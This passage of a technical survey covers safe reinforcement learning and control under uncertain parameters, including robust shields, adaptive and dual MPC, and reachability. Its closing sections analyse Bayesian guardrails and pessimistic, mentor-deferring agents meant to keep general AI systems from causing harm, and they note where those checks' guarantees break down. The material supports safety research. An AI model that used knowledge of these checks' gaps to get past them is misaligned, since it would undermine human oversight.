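If the robot had tried the action 1,000 times without falling, the Clopper-Pearson interval would still allow a risk of up to about 1%. A robot that faces a 1% risk at every step has a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible. Without a further assumption, a worst-case calculation must allow for a jump from any state straight into the hole.

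The simplest assumption is that the designer already knows which transitions can happen. For example, a robot in one corner of a room can't reach the opposite corner in one step. Galesloot and colleagues and Brorholt and colleagues both make this assumption. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also consider an alternative, in which the designer knows only that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 5% and the lower limits for the observed outcomes add up to more than 95%, less than 5% is left, which is too little for an unseen outcome. But if the real system has a 1% chance of a fall, this rule may remove the fall from the model.

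### Shields from a fixed set of data

Sometimes an agent must learn from old records alone because experimenting would be too dangerous or expensive. Galesloot and colleagues build an interval MDP from such records and allow an action only if, in the worst case, the agent could still reach its target safely afterwards with probability above 1 − θ (here θ is a threshold, not a parameter). They prove that, at the chosen confidence level, every allowed action meets this standard in the real system. For this result, they assume that every state has at least one such action.

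The shield was added to two existing algorithms that improve on the policy that produced the data, and each experiment was run 1,000 times on four benchmarks. On the largest, a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs for every amount of data. The shield usually helped most when data were scarce. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded algorithms performed about equally well.

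It is less clear how often the theorem applied. If a model has a million uncertain transitions and the total error probability is 10%, an action must be tried about 84,000 times for Hoeffding's inequality to give a margin of one percentage point, the size of the threshold in Pacman. When no action passes, the shield allows those closest to the safest one. The shield may then be useful for ranking actions, but it no longer certifies them.

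The threshold also applies only to risk from the present state onwards, not to risks the agent has already taken. With a threshold of 20%, an agent could take a 20% risk, survive, and take another. Over five such risks, the chance of an accident is 67%.

### Why a shield needs to keep a budget of risk

Heck and colleagues use an example like the following to prove that no shield for probabilistic safety can both guarantee a limit on the risk of a whole run and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Suppose an agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and one that certainly causes an accident, and the total probability of an accident must not exceed 50%. A policy that causes an accident in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but one that causes an accident in both is not. When the agent proposes the dangerous action in room A, the shield has no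 information about what the agent would have done in room B. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with an acceptable policy, and if it always allows such actions, it may permit an unacceptable one.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues nevertheless prove that their shield is sound and, under mild conditions, optimal. The two results are compatible because their shield requires more information from the agent. Before each step, the agent must divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. In the example, it could assign a risk of 1 to room A and 0 to room B, which averages 0.5, and the shield would then enforce that choice. When the probabilities are uncertain, the average must stay within the budget even in the worst case. If the probability of room A could be as high as 0.6, the agent may assign that room a risk of at most 0.83.

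Soundness means that every policy that follows the shield stays within the risk limit for all transition probabilities in the intervals. Optimality means that for any policy within the limit, the shield allows an equivalent one, apart from a loss of return that disappears when the shield calculates the worst-case risk exactly. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the safety guarantee also holds for the real system. Further theorems bound how much return the agent loses compared with the best safe policy, and this loss shrinks as the intervals narrow.

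The experiments covered two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. A shield built on best estimates often failed to meet the required level of safety with a small or moderate number of samples, while the robust shield met it whenever one existed. For a slippery version of Pacman with few samples, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield existed. With more data, the return under the robust shield approached that under a shield built on the true probabilities. The safety measurements are rough, because each used only 15 episodes and three training runs. The samples also came from a simulator that could try any action in any state, so the results leave out any accidents that collecting such data might cause in reality.

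### Learning the model while the shield is active

Brorholt and colleagues study the harder case in which the agent collects its own data in the real environment. Their algorithm counts transitions as the agent learns and rebuilds the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first, almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield relies on a fallback rule that permits the actions closest to the safest one.

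A robust shield can stop an agent from trying an action and learning that it is safe. An untried action has a wide interval, so its worst case looks the same as that of an action known to be dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield for random exploration on 5% of steps, which means the shield does not check every action during training. Without this exception, agents in two of the five test environments kept to the first acceptable route and missed better ones.

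The results over 100 repetitions were mixed. In the gravity problem, the final policy with the default shield was unsafe in about 4% of episodes, compared with 99.2% without a shield. The shielded policy earned a reward of 8.3, while an agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned 19.9 at a similar level of safety. In an aircraft problem, the shielded policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5%. The threshold applies separately in each state, and the shield in this problem mostly used its fallback rule. Robust shields were not always safer than optimistic ones, which assume the best case inside each interval. The robust shield kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route because less familiar routes had wider intervals.

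How far ahead the shield looked could matter even more. In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, but no episode was unsafe when it looked ahead 100 steps or more. Rebuilding the shield more often didn't consistently help. In the gravity problem, rebuilding it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 lowered the reward from 12.9 to −2.3.

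In *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)*, Bossens and Bishop (2022) propose an algorithm that gathers data more carefully. E4 treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to model it accurately. From a known state, the agent follows a nearly optimal policy if it has one, and otherwise heads for unknown states. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least. As soon as it risks exceeding its safety budget, it switches to an escape policy, which returns to known states as quickly as possible. E4 plans the escape for the worst model consistent with the data.

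Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, E4 finds a nearly optimal policy and keeps the expected long-term cost within the budget throughout learning. The number of samples and the computing time grow polynomially with the number of states. The proof requires that the agent can escape from unknown states even under worst-case assumptions, so the designer needs some prior knowledge of those states. If any unknown action might be irreversible, no escape policy can meet this requirement.

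### What it costs to make a continuous system finite

Trains and robots have continuous states, so a designer must divide these into cells before using an interval MDP. According to Feng and colleagues, this often greatly reduces both precision and safety.

The first drawback of dividing the state space into cells is that the model needs more data. Suppose the designer divides 300 m of track into 1 m cells and speeds from 0 to 20 m/s into 0.1 m/s cells, and allows 20 commands. The model then has 1.2 million combinations of state and command, and observing each one 1,000 times takes 1.2 billion observations. The continuous model has two unknown numbers, and a brake test at any one speed provides information about all other speeds.

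Coarser cells need less data but can misrepresent the motion. Suppose the speed cells are 0.5 m/s wide and the train decides every half second. Full braking at 0.7 m/s² lowers the speed by 0.35 m/s per decision, so a train between 19.5 and 20 m/s might still be in the same cell afterwards. A worst-case calculation can assume this outcome every time, in which case the train in the finite model brakes forever without slowing down.

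Counting transitions doesn't solve the problem. If speeds are spread evenly across the cell, about 30% of trains stay in it. But a train at 19.9 m/s always stays and one at 19.6 m/s always leaves. More data would only narrow the interval around 30%, which is wrong for both. The theorems of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow infinitely many real states, but only if the cell determines the transition probabilities that matter for safety. The gridworlds and games in these experiments were finite from the start, so their results don't measure how much is lost by discretising.

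### Limiting the expected cost instead

Robust constrained policy optimisation still considers the worst case over models but doesn't check individual actions. It looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return among those whose worst-case expected total cost stays within a limit. If an accident has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that causes an accident in one episode out of ten meets the constraint.

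Without model uncertainty, algorithms usually add the constraint to the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust the multiplier until the policy meets the limit. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, prove that this can fail when the model is uncertain. Their counterexample has two states. The main reward is 1 per step in the first state, and the constraint requires enough time in the second. In the first state, the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From the second state, the agent always returns to the first. A failure probability of 0.25 is worst for the reward, because the agent then leaves the first state most often, while 0.75 is worst for the constraint.

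Suppose each later step counts half as much as the one before, and the constraint requires a discounted score of at least 0.1176 in the second state. The best acceptable policy tries to leave half the time and earns 1.684. No penalty weight leads to this policy, because with a low weight the best policy never leaves and violates the constraint, while with a high weight it always tries to leave and earns only 1.455.

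Ma and colleagues' algorithm does not use a Lagrange multiplier. At each step, it estimates the worst-case values of the current policy. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a small tolerance, the algorithm updates the policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise, it updates the policy to increase the return. It keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. Ma and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a nearly optimal acceptable policy under certain conditions, including a limit on the size of the uncertainty set. In a grid world, the algorithm met the constraint in the worst case, while a method that ignored model uncertainty could violate it.

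These guarantees apply to the policy the algorithm returns. The policies it tries during training may break the limit, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real railway. A designer could train a policy in simulation and still put a shield between it and the brakes.

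## When is it better to prepare for all parameters in advance, and when to identify them during operation?

A designer can deal with unknown parameters in three ways. A fixed policy is safe for the whole initial parameter set Θ. A precomputed family contains a solution for each parameter value or range, and the system looks up the one it needs. A system that identifies parameters during operation narrows Θ after each observation and computes its next decision from the smaller set.

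For a train at 20 m/s, the fixed policy always allows 285.7 m for a stop. A train that follows this limit to a standstill covers that distance in 28.6 seconds. If its brakes were known to provide at least 0.9 m/s² of deceleration, the train could hold 20 m/s for another 63.5 m and arrive after 25.4 seconds. The fixed policy therefore adds about three seconds to each stop, which a railway might accept to avoid developing a more complex controller.

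| | Fixed policy | Precomputed family | Identification during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation before use | one robust design | grows quickly with the number of parameters | an initial set and a safe first plan |
| Computation per step | very little | a lookup | an update of Θ and a new plan |
| Early conservatism | high | high until measurements narrow the choice | high |
| Late conservatism | unchanged | depends on the width of Θ and the spacing of entries | falls as Θ shrinks |
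| Response to drift | none needed inside the initial set | fast, once a measurement reveals the change | Θ must grow between measurements |
| Informative data needed to perform well | none | enough to choose an entry | a continuing supply until Θ is small |

### Computing solutions in advance

Parametric programming solves an optimisation problem for all values of a parameter at once and returns the best option as a function of that parameter. Suppose θ = 1, the train's target command is u = 0.5, and passenger comfort limits the real acceleration, u + φ, to 0.55 m/s². The best command is 0.5 if φ is at most 0.05, and 0.55 − φ otherwise. The controller only has to store these two formulas and the value of φ at which they meet.

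Explicit MPC applies this idea to planning, with the current state as the parameter. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) explains that, for a quadratic objective and linear constraints, the states divide into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula for the commands. During operation, the controller finds the region containing the current state and evaluates its formula, with no optimisation. The formulas may no longer be linear if physical parameters also vary. In the example, if θ varied too, the second formula would become (0.55 − φ)/θ.

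The number of regions can also become very large. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control*, computed robust plans for a system with two states and a bounded disturbance. Planning 10 steps ahead took 1,648 regions and 174 KB of memory, while planning 70 steps took 42,700 regions and 27 MB. They report that looking up a plan is faster than solving the problem online only when there are not too many regions, and that solving online tends to work better for larger systems. Their algorithm looks up answers to a small problem for each step, which takes 36 KB however long the plan is, and coordinates those answers online. The regions in this example cover only the states, and each unknown physical parameter would add a dimension.

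A designer can precompute safe states as well as commands. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds every state from which the worst disturbance can force a collision, whatever the controller does. The usual method computes these states on a grid and rarely handles more than six dimensions. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) treats each parameter as an extra state variable that stays constant, and trains a neural network to approximate the unsafe states for all parameter values at once. In the first example, a vehicle whose maximum turning rate can change has to avoid another vehicle. Training took 75 minutes, barely longer than for a single turning rate. The largest problem had nine state variables and three parameters.

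Borquez and colleagues then simulated an engine failure that cut the vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. A controller that kept using the original safe set collided with its pursuer, while one that looked up the safe set for the lower turning rate narrowly escaped. At the moment of failure, however, the pursuer could already have forced a collision, and the vehicle escaped only because its engine recovered in time. The comparison did not include a fixed policy designed for the lower turning rate, which would have kept the vehicle out of such states from the start but also kept a greater distance on every journey. If a parameter can change suddenly, the system has to allow for the change before it happens, however fast the lookup is.

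### An entry must cover every remaining parameter value

A lookup needs a single parameter value, but measurements usually give only a set of possible values. Suppose they show that φ lies between 0.02 and 0.08. The entry for the midpoint, 0.05, gives a command of 0.5, and the real acceleration could reach 0.58, which is above the comfort limit. The entry for 0.08 gives a command of 0.47, which is safe for the whole range.

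Choosing the worst entry works here because a larger φ is always more harmful. In other problems, no single entry covers the rest. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar and its steering may be wired normally or in reverse. A left command avoids the pillar if the wiring is normal, and a right command avoids it if the wiring is reversed. The robot's position is safe under both entries, but neither command is safe for both wirings. The designer therefore needs entries for sets of parameters, where each entry contains one policy that is safe for its whole set. If the sets are boxes, the family is indexed by two bounds per parameter instead of one value, which doubles the number of index dimensions.

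*Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) presents a method that estimates unknown parameters from short, noisy trajectories and adds a margin to the reachability calculation for the uncertainty in those estimates. On a system with two state variables, the computed safe sets lay inside the true ones. The paper shows that without the margin, the calculation could label unsafe states as safe.

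A neural network adds approximation errors. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that when one network covers a family of safety problems, its errors can go in either direction, so it may silently classify unsafe states as safe in rare cases. Their problems differ in the arrangement of obstacles rather than in physical parameters, but the same difficulty applies. They design the network so that its remaining errors are on the cautious side. Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for their network and leave parameter uncertainty to future work.

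### Keeping a finite list of models

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) note that a system cannot effectively check an action against all models without extra assumptions about the range of the parameters. They say the standard remedies are to allow each parameter only finitely many values or to include a procedure that identifies the parameters. Their algorithm starts with a finite list of models, each with a controller and a machine-checked proof that the controller is safe if the model's equations are correct. The system deletes any model that an observation contradicts and takes only actions that every remaining model permits. If the list contains an accurate model, the system never takes an unsafe action.

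In a simulated cruise-control task, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, Fulton and Platzer's method had no crashes, while an earlier method had 204.

The guarantee depends on having an accurate model in the list, which is difficult when the parameter is continuous. Suppose a designer lists braking rates of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 m/s² for a train whose real rate is 0.85. A sensor with an error of up to 0.05 reads 0.88, and only the 0.9 model is consistent with that reading. The train then starts braking 222.2 m before its stopping point but needs 235.3 m to stop.

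The designer can prevent this by letting each entry stand for a range and deleting it only when the measurement rules out the whole range. With ranges 0.1 wide, the measurement leaves 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0, so the train allows 250 m. A system that stored the exact interval, 0.83 to 0.93, would allow 241 m.

### When identification is worth the computation

A single measurement can change a plan. In a simulation from *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022), a system could pass obstacles through a wide gap or a narrow one. With the initial parameter set, it could not plan a safe path through the narrow gap. The first update shrank the set by 42%, and the adaptive controller could then plan a path through the narrow gap.

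Identifying parameters during operation need not add much computation to a planner. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019) encloses the parameters in a cube, which keeps the size of the planning problem fixed, and reports only a moderate increase in computation over MPC that ignores uncertainty.

None of these studies compares all three designs on one task, so the choice depends mainly on the application. A fixed policy makes sense if it loses little performance, or if a parameter can change faster than the system can detect. A precomputed family suits a system that has only a few parameters, can measure them quickly and has little time to compute at each step. Identification is most useful when there are too many parameters to tabulate and the system will run long enough to benefit from what it learns. A designer can also combine the methods. In Feng and colleagues' design,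 the guard is a formula derived in advance, and the train fills in bounds that it learns while running.

### Acting in order to learn

Identification needs informative data, and an overly cautious system may never collect any. Suppose the train brakes only gently, with a command of −0.1. Changing θ from 0.8 to 1.2 alters the acceleration by only 0.04 m/s², which is less than the sensor's possible error of 0.05 m/s². The reading therefore reveals little about the brakes and gives no basis for less cautious control.

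Suppose instead that the train brakes fully for one second on open track, slows at 0.95 m/s² and then returns to 20 m/s at 0.5 m/s². This test delays the train by about 0.07 seconds and reduces the certified stopping distance from 285.7 to 222.2 m. Braking at the first station would provide the same information, so the test is worthwhile only if it affects an earlier decision, such as whether to accelerate with 300 m left.

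For the train, the safest command is also the most informative, but this isn't true of every system. Suppose a car must learn how much grip it has on a bend with a radius of 100 m, and its sensors can detect only whether it skids. Taking the bend at 10 m/s without skidding shows that the tyres can provide a sideways acceleration of at least 1 m/s², and repeating that trial adds nothing. To find out whether the tyres can provide 4 m/s², the car would have to take the bend at 20 m/s, which it cannot yet certify as safe.

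### Planning for future parameter updates

Feng and colleagues' river robot learned by trial and reward to use its lamp to look for information. A planner can instead estimate in advance how useful a test will be. Control engineers call this dual control, because each command both steers the system and produces data about it. Feldbaum posed the problem in 1960–61. Solving it exactly would mean planning a response to every possible future observation, which is rarely feasible.

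Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020), in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, include the value of learning in the planner's objective while keeping the constraints robust. *An explicit dual control approach for constrained reference tracking* (2022) does this by computing two tubes of predicted states for each plan:

1. The robust tube covers every parameter value in the current Θ, and it alone decides whether the plan is safe.
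2. To build the predicted tube, the planner uses its best estimate to simulate the measurements the plan would produce. It deletes the parameter values that those measurements would contradict and predicts the states again with the smaller sets.
3. The planner uses the predicted tube only to estimate the plan's cost, so it chooses an informative command only if it expects performance to improve.

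For the train's brake test, the best guess is a reading of −1.00, so the planner would expect θ − φ to lie in [0.95, 1.05] and the stopping distance to fall to 210.5 m. Until the real measurement arrives, every plan must still allow for 285.7 m. If the brakes are weaker than expected, the test is less useful, but the plan remains safe.

The 2022 paper compares this dual controller with a passive controller, which updates Θ but does not plan for the updates. The test system had two states and two unknown parameters and had to follow a changing target. Over 200 simulations, the average cost was 172.1 for the passive controller, 81.5 for the dual controller and 75.5 for a controller that knew the parameters. The passive controller made little use of one input because that input's effect was so uncertain, and in one run it did not use the input fully until step 34. For some true parameter values,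 however, ordinary operation provided enough information, and the passive and dual controllers performed about equally well.

Predicting learning over more steps reduced the cost but took longer to compute. With predictions over 2, 5 and 8 steps, the cost averaged 16.3%, 11.6% and 10.8% higher than with known parameters, and each decision took 0.5, 1.1 and 1.8 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the passive controller. Another simulation used three masses joined by springs and dampers, with six states and five unknown parameters. There, the dual controller reduced the cost from 135.6 to 85.4 but took 110.7 seconds per decision, although decisions were needed every 0.1 seconds. The passive controller took 105.4 seconds, but only the dual controller used a simplified form of the tube constraints, so the difference between these times does not show how much computation the planning for learning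 adds.

These planners can overestimate how much a test will reveal. The 2022 method predicts the exact parameter set after each measurement, but during operation the system stores a larger set with a simpler shape. *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (Parsi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) predicts the simpler set instead, which lowered costs over 500 simulations. In one run, the cost was 184.8 for a passive controller, 47.3 for the older dual method and 43.5 for the new one. The new method performed poorly in a few cases where the initial estimate was far from the true value.

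Another approach separates safety from exploration. In *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026), the controller reserves part of its input range for experiments. It computes a plan that stays safe under any experiment within that reserve, then chooses the most informative experiment. The designer can measure information in several ways, such as by the expected reduction in the variance of the parameter estimates. But an informative experiment may not improve performance, because it may reveal a parameter that doesn't affect any decision.

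### Optimistic exploration under a pessimistic constraint

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) extends safe exploration to reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions. Each option is now a whole policy, and the unknown is the function that determines the next state. A policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most a limit d.

ActSafe models the unknown function with a Gaussian process and keeps a set of functions consistent with the data. It bounds a policy's cost pessimistically, using the worst function in the set. It certifies a new policy if the worst-case cost of an already certified policy, plus a margin for how differently the two policies act, is at most the limit d. It explores optimistically, choosing the certified policy that could lead to the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. After a fixed number of exploration episodes,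 it switches to maximising reward.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode satisfies the cost limit. After enough exploration, the final policy is also within ε of the best one that ActSafe can reach from its starting policies. The theorem assumes that:

- the designer supplies at least one policy that is already safe;
- the unknown function and the cost have known Lipschitz constants, and the noise is Gaussian;
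- the designer has a bound on the function's norm, the same quantity that engineers have no practical way to derive for SafeOpt.

The limit applies to the expected cost, so a single episode can exceed it. The bound on the number of exploration episodes is also very large. Halving ε multiplies it by at least four, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by at least 64.

In two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the average model was unsafe, and so was an exploration method without constraints, although both later earned more reward. The experiments approximated the worst case using a finite number of simulated trajectories, so the theorem doesn't cover them exactly.

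As and colleagues also trained simulated robots to navigate from camera images. They replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and added a penalty wherever the networks disagreed. The robots first collected data for 200,000 steps, 4% of the training budget, with no safety requirement. ActSafe then violated the limit much less than three other methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. When rewards were rare, it did far better than a version that explored only for reward, and it exceeded the limit once across three tasks. The neural-network version of ActSafe has no safety guarantee, because the researchers tuned the penalty by experiment.

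### When safe exploration cannot reach the best option

Like SafeOpt, ActSafe starts with an initial set of options and certifies others step by step, so it may never find a better policy beyond an unsafe gap. Fulton and Platzer's method has a similar limit, because their proof that the system eventually deletes every wrong model requires that, in every state, each wrong model can be exposed by an action that is safe under all the listed models.

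Knowing the form of the equations can help a system reach safe settings that lie beyond unsafe ones. Suppose an engineer chooses the stiffness k of a machine's mounting while the machine is switched off. The machine then vibrates with amplitude 10/|k − M|, where M is positive and depends on an unknown load, and the amplitude must not exceed 2.5. If M = 10, settings are safe at 6 or below and at 14 or above. A method that starts at k = 2 and certifies each setting as safe only from neighbouring ones cannot get past 6. An engineer who knows the formula can measure an amplitude of 1.25 at k = 2, work out that M = 10 and go straight to 14 or above.

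Identifying a parameter during operation works only if the formula holds on both sides of the gap and a safe trial can reveal the parameter. The car on the bend has no such trial, even if its designer knows exactly how grip limits speed. The designer needs information from outside normal operation, for example from a skid test on an empty track, where losing grip does no harm.

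## Can the same check guard a general AI system?

The designer of the train's controller knows the equations of motion and lacks only a few numbers. Nobody has equations for everything a general AI system might affect when it writes software, gives medical advice or runs a business, so the uncertainty extends to the whole theory of how the world responds to an action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the robust constraint to such theories. Their guardrail rejects an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory.

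The guardrail would serve as the verifier in a programme called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme's three parts: a world model, which can be a probability distribution over theories; a safety specification, which defines unacceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. Bengio and colleagues study the verifier and consider it an open question whether anyone can carry out the whole programme. They assume a definition of harm already exists, possibly in everyday language, and treat different readings of it as different theories.

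*A list of core AI safety problems* describes a related plan based on formal proofs. Nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence can't cause a catastrophe, so the plan aims for guaranteed bounds on the probability of a catastrophe instead.

### A set of plausible theories

A theory τ gives a probability for every possible sequence of observations and a probability of harm for every action. The system starts with a prior probability P(τ) for each theory. After it has seen data D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability

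P(τ | D) = P(τ) P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(D | τ′),

where the sum runs over all theories τ′.

Probabilistic theories seldom make an observation impossible, so deleting only the contradicted ones would leave nearly all of them. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep τ if

P(τ | D) ≥ α × (total posterior probability of τ and every theory ranked above it).

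Suppose four theories have posterior probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and under them an action has a 0.1%, 0.2%, 20% and 90% chance of causing harm, respectively. With α = 0.1, the third theory stays in the set because its 10% is more than a tenth of the first three theories' combined 95%, but the fourth drops out. The guardrail estimates the risk at 20%, the highest prediction in the set. With α = 0.04, the fourth theory also stays, and the estimate rises to 90%. The average over all four, weighted by their probabilities, is only 6.6%, so a guardrail that used the average and a limit of 10% would allow the action.

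### Why the true theory stays in the set

Let τ* be the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

The theorem also covers observations that depend on earlier ones and on the system's own actions.

The proof follows the quantity W = 1/P(τ* | D). When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by

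(probability of z averaged over all theories) / (probability of z under τ*).

Because τ* is true, z occurs with the probability in the denominator. Taking the expected value over z cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of averaged probabilities, which is at most 1. W therefore never grows in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value with probability at most δ.

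W starts at 1/P(τ*), so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δP(τ*), which is more than α. Any theory with a posterior probability of at least α is in the set, because the total on the right of the rule can't exceed 1. So with that same probability, the set contains τ* at every step, and the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is at least the true probability.

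Here δ bounds the probability of excluding the true theory at any point in the run, as in the best confidence sets for linear bandits. A theory that drops out of one set can return in a later one, so the sets need not be nested. A system can still intersect them without increasing the risk of excluding the true theory.

The bound applies to each action separately, so a designer who wants to limit total risk still needs a budget, as with the shields for Markov decision processes.

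Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution, though they consider the independence assumption unrealistic. Here the guardrail uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough observations, this theory never underestimates the harm, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed.

### What a continuous parameter does to the bound

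The theorem assumes that there are countably many theories and the true one has a positive prior probability. A continuous prior violates the second assumption. If the train's full braking rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3 m/s², each exact value has probability zero. Then δP(τ*) is also zero, so no positive α is small enough.

A designer could replace the range with a grid of N values, each with a prior probability of 1/N. Then α must be below δ/N, or about 0.0001 for N = 1,024 and δ = 0.1. This condition follows from Bengio and colleagues' theorem, though they do not discuss grids. A finer grid needs a smaller α, which lets more theories into the set. If the theories are unrelated, the guardrail can become much more cautious, because any added theory might predict harm.

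But neighbouring values on a grid are closely related. Suppose the train measures its braking rate once and gets 0.95, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.025. With δ = 0.1, about 258 values stay in the set on a grid of 1,024, and about 2,580 on a grid of 10,240. Both sets run from 0.87 to 1.03, because refining the grid lowers α and each value's posterior probability by the same factor.

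The same proof therefore works without a grid if the system compares densities instead of probabilities. It keeps every value whose posterior density is at least δ times its prior density. At the true value, the ratio of prior to posterior density starts at 1 and never grows in expectation, so Ville's inequality applies again. This extension is derived from the paper's proof but does not appear in the paper. For the train, it certifies a stopping distance of 228.7 m after one reading, compared with 285.7 m before. The guardrail must still find the worst value in a continuous set, which brings back the difficulties of corners, grids and global search.

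With a grid, the true value may also lie between the points, as it did for the train with a finite list of braking rates. The posterior then concentrates on a nearby value, which may overstate the braking rate. The theorem doesn't rule out this error, because the true value had zero prior probability, but a Lipschitz margin for the gaps would cover it.

Bengio and colleagues discuss uncountable sets only for independent observations. Their proof that the posterior converges to the truth fails for these sets, and they call the question of when it does converge "a delicate problem". For smooth models with finitely many parameters, they cite the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under its conditions, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the true value, and the curve's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√t as the number of observations t grows.

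They also show that the posterior may never settle if the true theory is not among those the system considers. Suppose the system considers only two theories, that a coin lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, but the coin is fair. The logarithm of the odds between the theories then follows a random walk, so almost all the probability falls on one theory, later on the other, and keeps switching forever. In other cases the posterior settles on the theory that predicts the data best, but that theory may still be wrong about a rare kind of harm that the data do not contain.

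### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated bandit problem with ten arms. Each arm has ten known binary features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features earn reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The setup imitates a case where a user's profits conflict with safety.

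An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes. The guardrails reject any arm whose estimated probability of exploding is above a limit, and the episode ends if they reject every arm.

| Guardrail's estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| The true probability, which no real system would know | almost no deaths with a low limit, many with a limit of 10% |
| Average over the posterior | no deaths with a low limit, frequent deaths with a higher one |
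| Highest in the plausible set, α near 0 | almost every arm rejected, few deaths, little reward |
| Highest in the plausible set, α near 1 | few arms rejected, frequent deaths |
| The rule for independent observations | about as cautious as the plausible set with α near 0 |

Raising α increased the reward up to a point, but with a limit of 10%, a high α eventually led to so many early explosions that the reward began to fall. At intermediate values, the plausible set performed about as well as the average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the plausible set on performance alone.

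The argument for using the plausible set depends on its guarantee, which requires a very small α. Each list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing for α above about 0.001, and 90% confidence requires a value below 0.0001. In a separate test, risk estimates made with large values of α were too high much more often than the theorem guarantees. But they were usually too low for arms with a 50% chance of exploding, and most of the overestimates were for less dangerous arms.

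The simulation also satisfied the theorem's main assumptions. The true list was always among the 1,024 candidates, and the computer could calculate every posterior probability exactly, but neither would be true for a general AI system.

### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier design that doesn't require anyone to define harm. The agent collects theories, most probable first, until their total posterior probability exceeds β, then follows the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those theories is highest.

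This can prevent a catastrophe that nobody has described. Let E be any event that has never happened, and consider a theory that agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No data can count against this theory before E happens. If it is in the agent's set, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a better plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, lets a human mentor decide.

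Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of the theory that predicts zero reward after E. If w is one in a million, limiting this risk to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. The proof assumes that the true theory belongs to a known countable class, and that a program can recognise E within certain limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the probability of the true theory and make the bound less demanding.

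The mentor also keeps the agent from becoming too cautious. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor's behaviour from its posteriors, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and almost never defers to the mentor.

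The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. However large β is, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. These performance results hold only as time goes to infinity, and the agent requires too much computation except with very simple classes of theories.

### Does so much caution lead to paralysis?

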